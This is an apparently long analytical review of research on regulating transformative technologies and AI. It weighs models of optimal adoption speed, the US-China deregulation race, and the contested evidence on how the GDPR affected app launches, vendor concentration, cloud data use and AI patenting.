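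Callander argues that regulating AI is also politically difficult. As the industry grows, officials learn more about its harms, but companies gain the money and voter support to block new rules. Callander suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI before that happens, or keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. The chapter is a theoretical sketch, and its main example is the cryptocurrency industry's election spending.

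### When slower adoption is better

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a mathematical model of a similar problem. Each sector of an economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. The main version of the model makes four important assumptions:

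- The more capable the technology is, the more damage it does after a disaster.
- That damage is greater than the value of what the technology produces, so any sector that can switch back will do so.
- Some sectors cannot switch back.
- Society learns about the danger simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors use the technology.

A sector should then adopt the new technology only when

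N − O > p × s × [ O ÷ (r − gₒ) + (D − N) ÷ (r − gₙ) ]

Here N and O are what the sector would produce in a year with the new and old technologies, and D is the yearly damage after a disaster. The chance of a disaster this year is p, and the chance that the sector could not switch back is s. The discount rate, r, is how much less society values output that comes a year later, and gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

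The left side is the benefit of adopting now instead of waiting a year. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology, which is the old technology's output plus the net damage, forever. As years pass without damage, p falls and the new technology's advantage grows, until adoption becomes worthwhile. Sectors with the smallest potential damage should adopt first.

Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. They use a discount rate of 4%. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at the same rate is equivalent to losing about $71 today (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026)). If it improves by 3.8% a year, the equivalent loss is $500 (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038)). The benefits grow too, but a society that waits still gets most of them.

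In their worked example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that adopt the technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower-improving technology and almost 60 for the faster one.

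Private firms would adopt the technology sooner because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. In the model, a separate tax for each sector would correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about the damage in each. A simpler policy is to temporarily ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors, which resembles the AI Act's stricter treatment of high-risk uses.

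The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses nothing by waiting at first. Under the formula, no sector adopts the slower-improving technology for about 18 years. If the damage is smaller than the value of what the technology produces, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and stress that nobody knows the true values of the main numbers.

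The assumption that society learns by waiting is the most contested. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that many harms become visible only when people use a technology. Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Its expected value is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 per period, and without any way to learn more, society should reject it. Gans's framework gives these totals if full use in the first period, or a laboratory test, would settle the question, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first:

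| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only in use, adoption reversible | +0.43 | 0 |
| Harm shows only in use, adoption irreversible | −0.38 | 0 |
| Laboratory tests reveal harm, adoption reversible | +0.43 | +0.63 |

In the first row, society accepts a small expected loss to find out whether the technology is safe, then keeps it only if it is. If society waited, it would learn nothing and never adopt the technology. If tests can reveal the harm, waiting is better. Whether to slow a technology down therefore depends on how its harms are discovered and whether people can stop using it. The answers will differ, for example, between a homework chatbot and a model that can help design a virus.

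*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes combining the two approaches. A regulator would decide whether to release a system at once or test it on a limited scale, then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer puts the burden of proof on regulators. He argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and leave most problems to courts, competition and experience. Delay also does harm, in his view. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people die in avoidable crashes every year that the cars stay off the road, and everyone forgoes the income that a useful technology would have brought. Politicians easily overlook these losses because nobody can name the people who would have been saved.

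Acemoglu and Lensman's model already includes the benefits lost through delay. They therefore disagree with Thierer about how large that loss is compared with the danger, and whether society can repair the damage afterwards. Thierer's approach suits a faulty app, which a company can withdraw before compensating its users, but not an engineered pandemic, because no court could undo the harm and the company responsible could not pay for it.

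### The race between countries

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) challenges the argument that the United States must avoid regulation to stay ahead of China. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". Both governments have reasoned this way. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that had been in the draft, but kept strict content controls. Abiri argues that if each country removes safeguards to get ahead of the other, neither gains much ground and both face more dangerous technology.

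Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules cause delays long enough to matter, and being first adds more security than the lack of safeguards takes away.

On the first point, Abiri cites a popular ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots' answers, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change employers. On one widely used knowledge test, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but such gaps shrink automatically once both countries' models approach full marks.

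Abiri's evidence that safety rules cause little delay is weaker. IBM reported that common data standards cut the time it needed to clear data for use by about 60%, but this is the company's account of its own programme. Firms that completed a British regulator's trial scheme for financial products received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been more promising to begin with. A survey in which investors welcomed clear rules covered digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI. Abiri also draws on Anu Bradford's work on Europe's technology gap and on studies of environmental rules.

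To show that China regulates AI too, Abiri notes that a mandatory security assessment held back a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu for about six months. The example undermines the claim that China is an unregulated rival, but it also supports the argument that regulation slows innovation, because six months is a long delay if leads in AI last only months. Abiri replies that most leading Chinese models passed the assessment within weeks once the paperwork was standardised.

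On security, Abiri expects deregulation to bring more disinformation and cyberattacks at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. Much of this rests on forecasts and scenarios, especially for the long term. Abiri also considers the best arguments for racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities: that democracies must build it first so that it reflects their values, and that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study. Abiri answers that stolen or leaked models would soon spread to other countries, and that researchers could keep their access under regulation. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, for example, biologists continued research on recombinant DNA under strict containment rules.

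Abiri replies less convincingly to the argument that an early lead could grow as AI systems help to build their successors. The reply rests partly on the treaty banning chemical weapons, which still allowed defensive research. But chemical weapons do not help people invent better ones, and figures from 2024 cannot show how long a lead would last once AI did most of the research.

The strongest answer to Abiri accepts that leads are short. A country may fear being behind in cyberattack or military planning, even briefly, without believing that it can win permanently. If rivals are only months apart, a modest delay could reverse their positions. Even if both countries would be safer with rules, either may lose by adopting them alone. Abiri proposes international coordination, with ways for each country to check the other's safety measures. That proposal supports rules that bind both countries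 more than it supports one country acting first.

But this answer does not justify opposing every national rule. For instance, a rule requiring a developer to protect its model's weights from theft takes the developer some time to follow, but it could delay a rival much longer, because the rival would have to build its own model.

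## Compliance costs, new firms and market concentration

A compliance cost of €200,000 equals 10% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €2 million, but only 0.01% for a firm with sales of €2 billion. The GDPR creates several such fixed costs, including legal advice, a data protection officer and software that tracks where a company keeps each person's data.

Compliance costs stop a firm from launching a product only if they raise the total cost above what the firm expects the product to earn. Suppose that a start-up expects to earn €1.1 million from a product that costs €1 million to develop. If complying with the law costs another €200,000, the start-up won't launch it. A large company with the same idea may still go ahead, because it already employs lawyers and a data protection officer for its other products. It loses that advantage if the law requires new work for each product, such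 as a separate risk assessment, because it then has to pay the extra €200,000 too.

Either company would launch a product that it expected to earn €3 million. Fixed costs therefore eliminate the products that firms expect to earn the least, and the loss to society depends on how accurate those expectations are.

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but a growing firm then faces the whole cost at once when it crosses the size limit. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied this in France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below the limit. Firms just below it also innovated less in response to rising demand, presumably because growing would have pushed them over. The economists fitted an economic model to these patterns and estimated that the rules reduced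 innovation in France as a whole by 5% to 6%.

Almost all of that loss was in incremental innovation. For a firm with just under 50 employees, a small improvement that requires three more may not be worth the new obligations, while a breakthrough takes the firm so far past 50 that they hardly matter. The economy-wide figure depends on the model, and the study covers labour rules rather than data rules. But it compares similar firms in the same country, which makes it good evidence that size thresholds can discourage innovation.

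### What German firms report

Two organisations have repeatedly asked German firms how the GDPR affects innovation. Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, asks whether the law caused innovation projects to fail, or stopped firms from attempting them, in the previous 12 months. In 2019, 14% of firms said yes. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the figure was between 56% and 100% in every annual survey from 2020 to 2024. The economic research institute ZEW found in 2019 that 35% of firms thought the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% thought it had helped, and 40% saw no effect. Complaints were most common in finance, media and professional services.

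A project can become more complicated and still succeed, so ZEW's question about added complexity should attract more complaints than Bitkom's question about failure, and in 2019 it did. A year later Bitkom's figure had at least quadrupled, although the law's text had not changed. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that the effects took time to appear. Changes in the question's wording, the answer options or the firms surveyed could also have caused the jump.

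The 100% figure is hard to take literally. It would mean that every respondent lost at least one project a year to the GDPR, even though some firms rarely innovate or hold little personal data. Either the question was put only to a selected group, or many firms used it to express a general dislike of the law.

The organisations' questions about AI are easier to compare because they cover the same subject in the same year. In 2024, 52% of Bitkom's respondents said that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, while 24% of respondents to ZEW's survey of the information economy said that it hindered or prevented such use. The gap must therefore come from the wording or from who answered. Both figures had risen since the early 2020s, so the upward trend is more believable than either percentage.

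*The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation in Firms* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2022) used ZEW's data to estimate how much innovation was lost, which neither survey shows. It found no fall in total innovation up to 2020, as measured by sales of new products and savings from new processes. But sales from radical innovations (products new to the market) fell by 0.9%, while sales from incremental ones rose by 1.8%. Most of the change came from smaller and younger firms, service firms and those selling to other businesses.

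Blind and colleagues explain the rise in incremental innovation by a version of the Porter hypothesis, the claim that well-designed regulation prompts innovation that offsets some or all of its cost. They argue that firms had to reorganise their data to comply with the GDPR and discovered ways to improve their products in the process.

Martin and von Grafenstein offer the less flattering explanation that firms may only have reworked existing products to comply with the law, making changes that customers would not pay extra for. Even firms that said the GDPR obstructed innovation had 1.6% more sales from incremental innovations and 1.2% fewer from radical ones. These firms would have had less reason to complain if the new products had been valuable.

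The sales figures cannot settle this disagreement. When a firm replaces an old product with a compliant version, all revenue from that version may count as sales from an innovation, even if customers buy no more than before. The rise in incremental sales is therefore weak evidence of a benefit, while the fall in radical sales is more clearly a loss. That loss is small, but it would add up if it recurred every year, and the data end in 2020.

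GDPR compliance has been a continuing expense. Six years after the regulation began to apply, nearly 80% of German firms in Bitkom's surveys had not fully implemented it. A third expected the burden to grow, and 12% expected it to shrink. Yet Martin and von Grafenstein know of no study that systematically links firms' compliance burdens to their innovation. Fixed compliance costs could explain the results for small and young firms, but so could losing access to data or investors.

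### Profits and sales

The 2022 version of Frey and Presidente's *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* uses company accounts to estimate the cost of the GDPR. It compares firms in 61 countries that were more and less exposed to European markets, before and after the law applied. Exposed firms' profits fell by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while large ones showed no significant effect.

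A 2% fall in sales can reduce profits by 8% even if compliance adds nothing to a firm's costs. A firm with sales of 100 and costs of 75 makes a profit of 25. If its sales fall to 98 and its costs stay the same, its profit falls to 23, a drop of 8%. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't show that compliance costs reduced profits. The contrast between small and large technology companies is better evidence that compliance has fixed costs. Lower profits leave less money for research, though the total number of new patents did not fall.

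### Four million apps

Mobile apps are a good place to look for products lost to regulation, because many developers are very small and every launch is public. The widely cited *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 and attributed the mass disappearance of apps in 2018 to the GDPR.

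Google publishes no catalogue of apps, so the team built one. They looked up the apps they knew about, added the similar apps that Google suggested, and repeated this until the only unfamiliar suggestions were new products. They then checked every app each quarter and counted permanent disappearances as exits. New apps often took months to appear among the suggestions, so a simple count would have shown a false decline in launches near the end of the period. To avoid this, the team compared launches after equal waiting times, for example by counting only the apps found by the quarter after launch.

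The number of apps in the store rose to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by about a third during 2018. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been disappearing before the GDPR approached. In the second quarter of 2018, when it began to apply, 600,000 did. Launches fell as well:

| | Change after the GDPR applied |
|---|---|
| New apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
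| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

Janßen and colleagues consider the fall in launches much more important than the exits. The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so few people missed them. But the number of popular new apps fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that many of the apps that were never launched would have been popular. It also suggests that developers are poor at predicting success, because if they could tell which apps would succeed, higher costs would have stopped only the ones that nobody wanted.

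The study's main weakness is that it has no control group, because the GDPR applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based. Janßen and colleagues compared developers in the EU with those in six other countries, including India and Japan, and found no clear difference. In the year after the law began to apply, 42.1% of EU developers' apps disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in the other countries. They concluded that the law had affected developers everywhere, but the figures would be the same if something unrelated to the law had caused the disappearances.

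### The estimated loss to consumers

Janßen and colleagues then estimated the effect on consumer surplus, which is the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them. In their model, each person chooses the app they like most or no app at all. The parameter σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily one app can replace another. If σ is 1, apps are perfect substitutes and people lose nothing when half of them disappear. They estimated σ at 0.36 from changes in usage as the number of apps rose and fell.

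They took the apps available in the second quarter of 2017, deleted 47.2% of them at random, and calculated how much consumer surplus remained. If all apps were equally attractive and most people chose none in a given quarter, the result would be approximately

share of consumer surplus remaining = (share of apps remaining)^(1 − σ)

With 52.8% of apps remaining, this gives 0.528^0.64, or about 0.66, which is a loss of roughly a third. The full model, which allows for differences between apps, gives a loss of 32%.

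The 32% loss would appear only after all the apps from before the GDPR had gone and smaller generations had replaced them, which would take years, so nobody suffered it in 2019. The estimate also depends heavily on assumptions about how easily apps can be replaced and how well developers can predict success. If apps were easier to replace, with a σ of 0.75, the loss would be about 13%. If developers had even a faint idea of which apps would succeed, they would give up fewer of the good ones. The installation figures in the table fit a correlation of 0.12 between expected and actual quality, which is close to no foresight but still reduces the estimated loss to 17.5%. Since this version fits the evidence on successful apps better, 17.5% is a more reasonable reading of the study than the headline 32%.

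Janßen and colleagues also compared the loss with the value of better privacy. They put the loss at $28.74 per user per year, while earlier research implied that the drop in apps' requests for sensitive data was worth between $1.13 and $11.25. But converting consumer surplus into dollars requires an estimate of how people respond to app prices, and they acknowledge that they had no good way to make one. They advise against relying heavily on their dollar figures, as this comparison does. The same uncertainty makes it less certain that having fewer apps is a loss at all. If the true consumer surplus was less than 28% of their estimate, the store had too many apps before the GDPR, because the last ones launched cost more than they were worth.

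### Google's purge

The number of exits received much of the attention. ITIF (2022), a technology-policy think tank, made it a "fact of the week". Kollnig and Binns (2022), two Oxford computer scientists, replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google had probably removed most of those apps itself. They pointed out that developers pay Google a single $25 fee, so abandoned apps had accumulated for ten years. Apple charges $99 a year, so abandoned apps are steadily removed from its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and according to Kollnig and Binns it then removed those that did not.

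Daily figures support them. On 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, the store lost 116,654 apps in one day. It lost about 500,000 more by the end of April. The number then held steady for several weeks before falling again from 19 May. Thousands of independent developers would be unlikely to withdraw their apps on the same day in March, but a company enforcing a new policy could easily remove that many.

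The number of apps in Apple's store did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third, in line with a decline that had begun in 2016. Europe brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so a developer who found the GDPR too expensive could have withdrawn only from Europe and kept its revenue from elsewhere. Janßen and colleagues found that the apps missing from the Play Store had disappeared outside the EU as well. Withdrawing everywhere may have been simpler for an app that earned almost nothing, but removal by Google is a more natural explanation.

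Janßen and colleagues offered other evidence that the GDPR caused the exits, but most of it is equally consistent with a purge by Google. Apps that requested sensitive data were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. The apps that disappeared had received few updates. This could mean that their developers did not want to pay for compliance, or that these were the outdated apps Google wanted to remove.

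The critique has weak points too. Kollnig and Binns date part of the purge to 2018 because the number of apps did not fall in 2017, which comes close to assuming their conclusion. They also cite a 16% rise in app downloads during 2018 as evidence against major harm to the market, but the missing apps had so few users that downloads could have risen anyway. They accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. Only Google knows how many apps it removed and why, and without those records nobody can determine how many exits were due to Google and how many to the GDPR.

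Joel Waldfogel, who co-wrote the app study, answered critics in the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022). He accepted that Google "did some of its own cleanup" but said that the exits mattered little and that the real harm was the fall in launches. He added that Apple's store had also seen more exits and fewer launches. He was probably wrong that exits rose there, because if fewer apps arrived while the total stayed the same, fewer must also have left.

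Waldfogel's argument about launches had better support. Kollnig and Binns had shown that Apple's total number of apps held up, but that total does not measure how many apps were new. Janßen and colleagues found that launches fell by about half on both stores, from roughly 200,000 a quarter on each until mid-2017. Google's purge cannot explain the fall at Apple. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search system discouraged launches, but those changes did not apply to Apple either.

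This does not prove that the GDPR caused the fall. Launches began to drop on both stores before the law applied. Developers may have been preparing for it, but easy ideas for new apps may also have been running out, and there is no control group to separate the two explanations. It is also unclear how long the fall lasted. Janßen and colleagues cite one tracking company's figure of about 60,000 new Google apps a quarter in 2020. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports another company's figure of 114,800 a month, nearly six times that rate.

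A survey of 650 German app developers is the most direct evidence that the GDPR had some effect, because the developers named the cause themselves. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Among those who earned money from advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. The survey missed developers who had left the business and ideas that nobody had started to build, so it may understate the effect. Still, its figures suggest that the GDPR reduced launches by less than half.

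Many developers also seem to have ignored the law. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in tracking by outside companies. *GDPR Compliance in Privacy Policies of Mobile Apps* (2025) found that about 92% of 470 privacy policies in the two stores lacked basic information the law requires. Developers who do not comply avoid most of the cost, though fear of a fine may still have kept more cautious people from launching apps.

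The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the GDPR drove a third of apps out of the Play Store. The law plausibly reduced launches, but nobody has established by how much, and the estimated loss to consumers depends on that number. For instance, if the law reduced the number of apps by a third instead of 47.2%, the model's estimate of the loss would fall from 32% to about 20%, even if developers had no foresight.

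No later version has resolved the dispute. Kesler, another co-author, lists a 2023 version that is still a working paper. The CV that Waldfogel (2026) updated in January does not list the study among the journal articles.

### Concentration among web-technology vendors

A rule can increase the largest companies' market share even when the number of products recovers. The best evidence comes from vendors of the tools that websites use to sell advertising or measure their audience. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, the number of vendors per site fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Martin and von Grafenstein put the drop for advertising vendors at about 24%.

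Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration rose by 17%. Concentration can rise even if every vendor loses customers. If the largest vendor drops from 50 websites to 48 while its two rivals each drop from 25 to 18, the largest vendor's market share grows from 50% to 57%.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a larger sample of more than 110,000 websites, followed until six months after the GDPR began to apply. All vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and audience measurement. Even websites outside the GDPR's reach cut back on vendors.

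Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker predicted in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015) that privacy law would favour large firms, even though it imposes costs on everyone. In their theory, a person has to make the effort of consenting once for each company, however many services it offers. Suppose consenting takes 2 units of effort. A large company offers five services worth 1 unit each, so consenting to its terms brings a net benefit of 3. A start-up offers a better version of one service, worth 1.5 units, but consenting to its terms brings a net loss of 0.5. The start-up can make up the difference by lowering its price, but not if the service is free and funded by advertising.

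The theory predicted the rise in concentration but may not explain it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites' consent requests did not account for the increase, which came mainly from vendors that use personal data and from the growing shares of Google and Facebook. A more likely reason is that websites feared being held responsible for how their vendors handled data, so they kept the vendors they trusted most. Fixed costs would also favour large vendors, but they should push small ones out gradually as the costs come due, not within a week.

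The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, as websites went back to using about as many vendors as before. It lasted longer in advertising, where vendor use was still about 6% lower at the end of the year. In mobile apps, Kollnig and colleagues found that a few large companies still controlled most tracking after the GDPR, as before. Neither study of websites counted vendors' new products, so the harm to innovation is inferred from the fact that new firms tend to innovate more. For most types of vendor, the rise in concentration lasted about seven months, which is unlikely to have harmed innovation much.

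## Limits on the use of personal data

A firm that can pay its compliance costs may still be unable to get the data it needs. The GDPR prohibits almost no uses of personal data outright, but as Martin and von Grafenstein explain, meeting its conditions can take a long time and is sometimes impossible, for instance when the firm can no longer contact the people the data is about.

Limits on the use of personal data most restrict uses that a firm thinks of after collecting the data. Suppose an online supermarket wants to train a model to plan its customers' meals. It collected their order histories to deliver groceries, and the purpose limit stops it from freely reusing them for something else. It may need a new legal basis, which often means asking every customer for consent and training only on data from those who agree. It may also have deleted the old orders, because data minimisation requires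 firms to keep only what the stated purpose needs. If it has removed the link between orders and customers, the data still show which foods people buy together, but not how one family's tastes change over a year.

Cautious organisations also give up data they could lawfully use. Economists at a major European public institution told Martin and von Grafenstein that they had to limit their collection of prices from websites in case they also picked up personal data from product reviews. These limits made their price data worse.

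### Firms with their own customers

People share data much more readily with a company they already use than with third parties. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study of a large, well-known company that had to ask its customers for consent again under the GDPR. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%. But only 4.7% agreed to share their location, and 3.5% let the company pass their data to third parties. At a rate of 3.5%, a start-up that needed data on 100,000 people would need a partner with almost three million customers.

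In *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data*, Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2022) built an economic model in which firms can collect data from their own customers or buy it from other firms. In the model, a law that makes data harder to trade hurts the buyers most. A firm with few customers has no good substitute for the data it buys, so it keeps buying at a higher cost, while the seller can still use its own data. A law that limits what firms collect from their own customers does about equal harm to large and small firms that rely on data. The GDPR both makes data harder to trade and limits what firms can collect from their own customers.

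They tested the model on California's privacy law, which lets people stop companies from selling their data. The sample covered 15,642 firms with voice products, such as apps for Amazon's Alexa assistant, from 2017 to early 2022. After the law, these firms' return on assets (profit relative to the value of what a firm owns) was 1.59% lower than that of similar firms without voice products. For voice firms with few customer reviews or low ratings, it was up to 2.87% lower. An earlier version of the paper, *Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data* (2021), found that customer ratings rose for products from firms that had their own data.

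Canayaz and colleagues used reviews and ratings to judge how much data a firm had, but a product with few reviews may simply be a poor product. The pandemic, which began soon after the law took effect, may also have hurt weak firms more. In an industry survey, only 1% to 5% of people used their new right to opt out of data sales. But many firms stopped selling data before the law applied, so buyers could have lost their supply anyway. The results fit the theory that newcomers suffer most, though profits are only indirect evidence about innovation.

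### Online tracking

The GDPR reduced online tracking less than the low consent rates for third parties would suggest. Martin and von Grafenstein report that European news sites set about 87 third-party cookies per European visitor just before the law applied, 32 just after, and 58 later. One study found that the number of trackers on European websites kept increasing throughout. Estimates of the share of people who refuse tracking range from 5% to 15%. Several studies found that website visits, advertising revenue or online sales fell by a similar percentage, although some of the missing visits still happened and websites could no longer record them. Martin and von Grafenstein think tracking recovered partly because regulators tolerated consent notices that push people to agree. If so, firms would lose more data under stricter enforcement than they have so far.

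### Cloud storage and computing

The broadest evidence on how much data firms use comes from the billing records of one of the largest providers of cloud services, which are storage and computing power rented over the internet. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) compared about 16,000 firms in the EU with about 16,000 in the United States. They compared firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud services before the GDPR. They excluded firms with data in both places, because the law might cover only part of it, and ended the main analysis in March 2020 to avoid the effects of the pandemic.

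EU and American firms had followed similar trends before May 2018. In the first year after the GDPR applied, EU firms stored 12.9% less data than the trend among American firms implied, and in the second year 25.7% less. They also used 15.4% less computing in the second year. These percentages are slightly too high because Demirer and colleagues treat changes in logarithms as percentages. Converted exactly, the second-year reductions are about 23% for storage and 14% for computing.

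These figures reflect faster growth in American firms' use of cloud services, not the deletion of a quarter of European firms' data. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022.

To check whether firms had simply moved their data to another provider or to their own servers, Demirer and colleagues looked separately at firms that used only this provider and at start-ups, which rarely own servers. Both groups showed similar declines. Cloud prices did not diverge between the two regions. Storage fell somewhat more in countries where firms considered the privacy regulator strict, as expected if the GDPR were the cause, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

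### From a ratio to a cost

Demirer and colleagues estimated what the GDPR cost these firms by treating it as a tax on data. For every euro a firm spends on storage, it also pays for security and for handling requests to see or delete data, and it risks a fine. They assumed that the law put no such tax on computing, so a firm should respond by using less storage relative to computing. They inferred the size of the tax from the size of that shift.

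The calculation depends on how easily firms can replace storage with computing. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.4 and data become 10% more expensive relative to computing, firms will use about 4% more computing per unit of storage. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from changes in cloud prices, which differ between data centres. Their estimates were 0.44 for software firms, 0.41 for services and 0.32 for manufacturers. These values are low because firms need computing power to use stored data.

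In simplified form, the step from the ratio to the cost is

1 + λ = (R₁ ÷ R₀)^(1/σ)

Here λ is the increase in the cost of data, and R₀ and R₁ are the amount of computing per unit of storage before and after the law. R₁ excludes changes due to cloud prices or to trends that American firms also experienced. If the ratio rises by 8% and σ is 0.4, then 1 + λ is 1.08^2.5, or about 1.21, so data have become 21% more expensive. The result is sensitive to σ, since the same 8% rise would imply a 29% increase in cost if σ were 0.3 and a 17% increase if it were 0.5.

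Demirer and colleagues made a more detailed version of this calculation for each firm. Demirer and colleagues put the average increase at 20% in the first version of the paper, and at 22.4% in the 2026 revision:

| | Data stored | Computing | Estimated rise in cost of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25.3% | −15.0% | 28.1% |
| Services | −18.0% | −10.0% | 20.3% |
| Manufacturing | −40.4% | −32.2% | 15.3% |

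The increase was about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest. It had little effect on total costs because storage accounts for only 23% of what firms spend on storage and computing, and both are a small part of most budgets. Production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing, or about €18 billion a year across the three. That figure excludes fixed compliance costs and any harm to innovation.

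### Did the GDPR cause the gap?

Martin and von Grafenstein accept that European firms' cloud use probably fell behind and think the GDPR obstructs the use of data. But they reject the study as evidence of either the law's effect or its cost.

Martin and von Grafenstein's main objection is that the GDPR regulates the processing of data, which includes computing as well as storage. If the law made both more expensive by the same percentage, firms would have no reason to shift from one to the other, and the shift would need another cause. Demirer and colleagues reply that if computing also became more expensive, their method understates the rise in the cost of data. For example, if the law raised the cost of data by 40% and of computing by 15%, the method would show an increase of only 22% (1.40 ÷ 1.15). This reply assumes that the law raised the cost of data more, which is plausible because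 a firm that stores more data has more to lose in a breach and more requests to answer. But Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt that higher costs are the main obstacle. Surveys and anecdotes suggest that firms more often avoid using data because they are unsure of the law or believe it forbids the use.

They also find it implausible that a privacy law would affect manufacturers most, since software and service firms handle more personal data. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have found it easier to comply by cutting back on data, because their business depends on it less.

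The model does not explain the manufacturers' decline. With a σ of 0.32, a 15.3% rise in the cost of data would reduce storage by only about 4% relative to computing. The rise would barely change manufacturers' use of computing, which supposedly became no more expensive, yet that use fell by 32%. Either something other than the GDPR caused most of the fall, or the law affected manufacturers in ways the model leaves out.

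Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that the American AI boom, which began at about the same time as the GDPR, could explain why American firms' cloud use grew faster. But training AI models takes a great deal of computing, so one would expect the boom to widen the gap in computing more than the gap in storage, and the storage gap widened more. The study also excluded multinationals, including the technology giants that led the boom.

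The gap in cloud use is well established, and the GDPR probably accounts for some of it. The estimated cost of data is much less certain, because it depends on the assumption that the law caused the entire shift from storage to computing.

A gap in data matters here only if firms with less data innovate less. *Uncertainty and Investments in Data and RD* (2025) examined Italian firms from 2002 to 2024 and found that having more data led them to invest more in research and development. To separate cause from effect, it used changes in firms' data that the GDPR caused. This method works only if the GDPR affected research spending through data alone. The law could also have reduced that spending by adding compliance costs or discouraging investors, and the study would then wrongly attribute those effects to data.

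### The direction of AI research

Developers who cannot get enough data may turn to methods that need less. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) looked for this change in AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. They classed methods such as deep learning, which finds patterns in very large datasets, as data-intensive. Their data-saving category includes systems that follow rules written by people, training on artificial data, and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another.

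AI research moved towards data-intensive methods over the 2010s. After the GDPR, patent applicants with more business in the EU shifted slightly towards data-saving ones. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, data-saving patents rose by 1.6% and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5%. The change came mainly from firms based in the EU, but the United States kept a wide lead even in data-saving patents. Total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1%, and established companies became more dominant.

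A 1.1% fall is tiny compared with the 2018 forecast that the GDPR would make Europe a second-tier power in AI. But the data end in 2021, before the boom in chatbots, and patent data do not capture the release of new models. The distinction between methods that need a lot of data and those that need little has also become less clear. A European firm can adapt a large language model with a few thousand examples of its own, but the company that built the model used an enormous amount of data.

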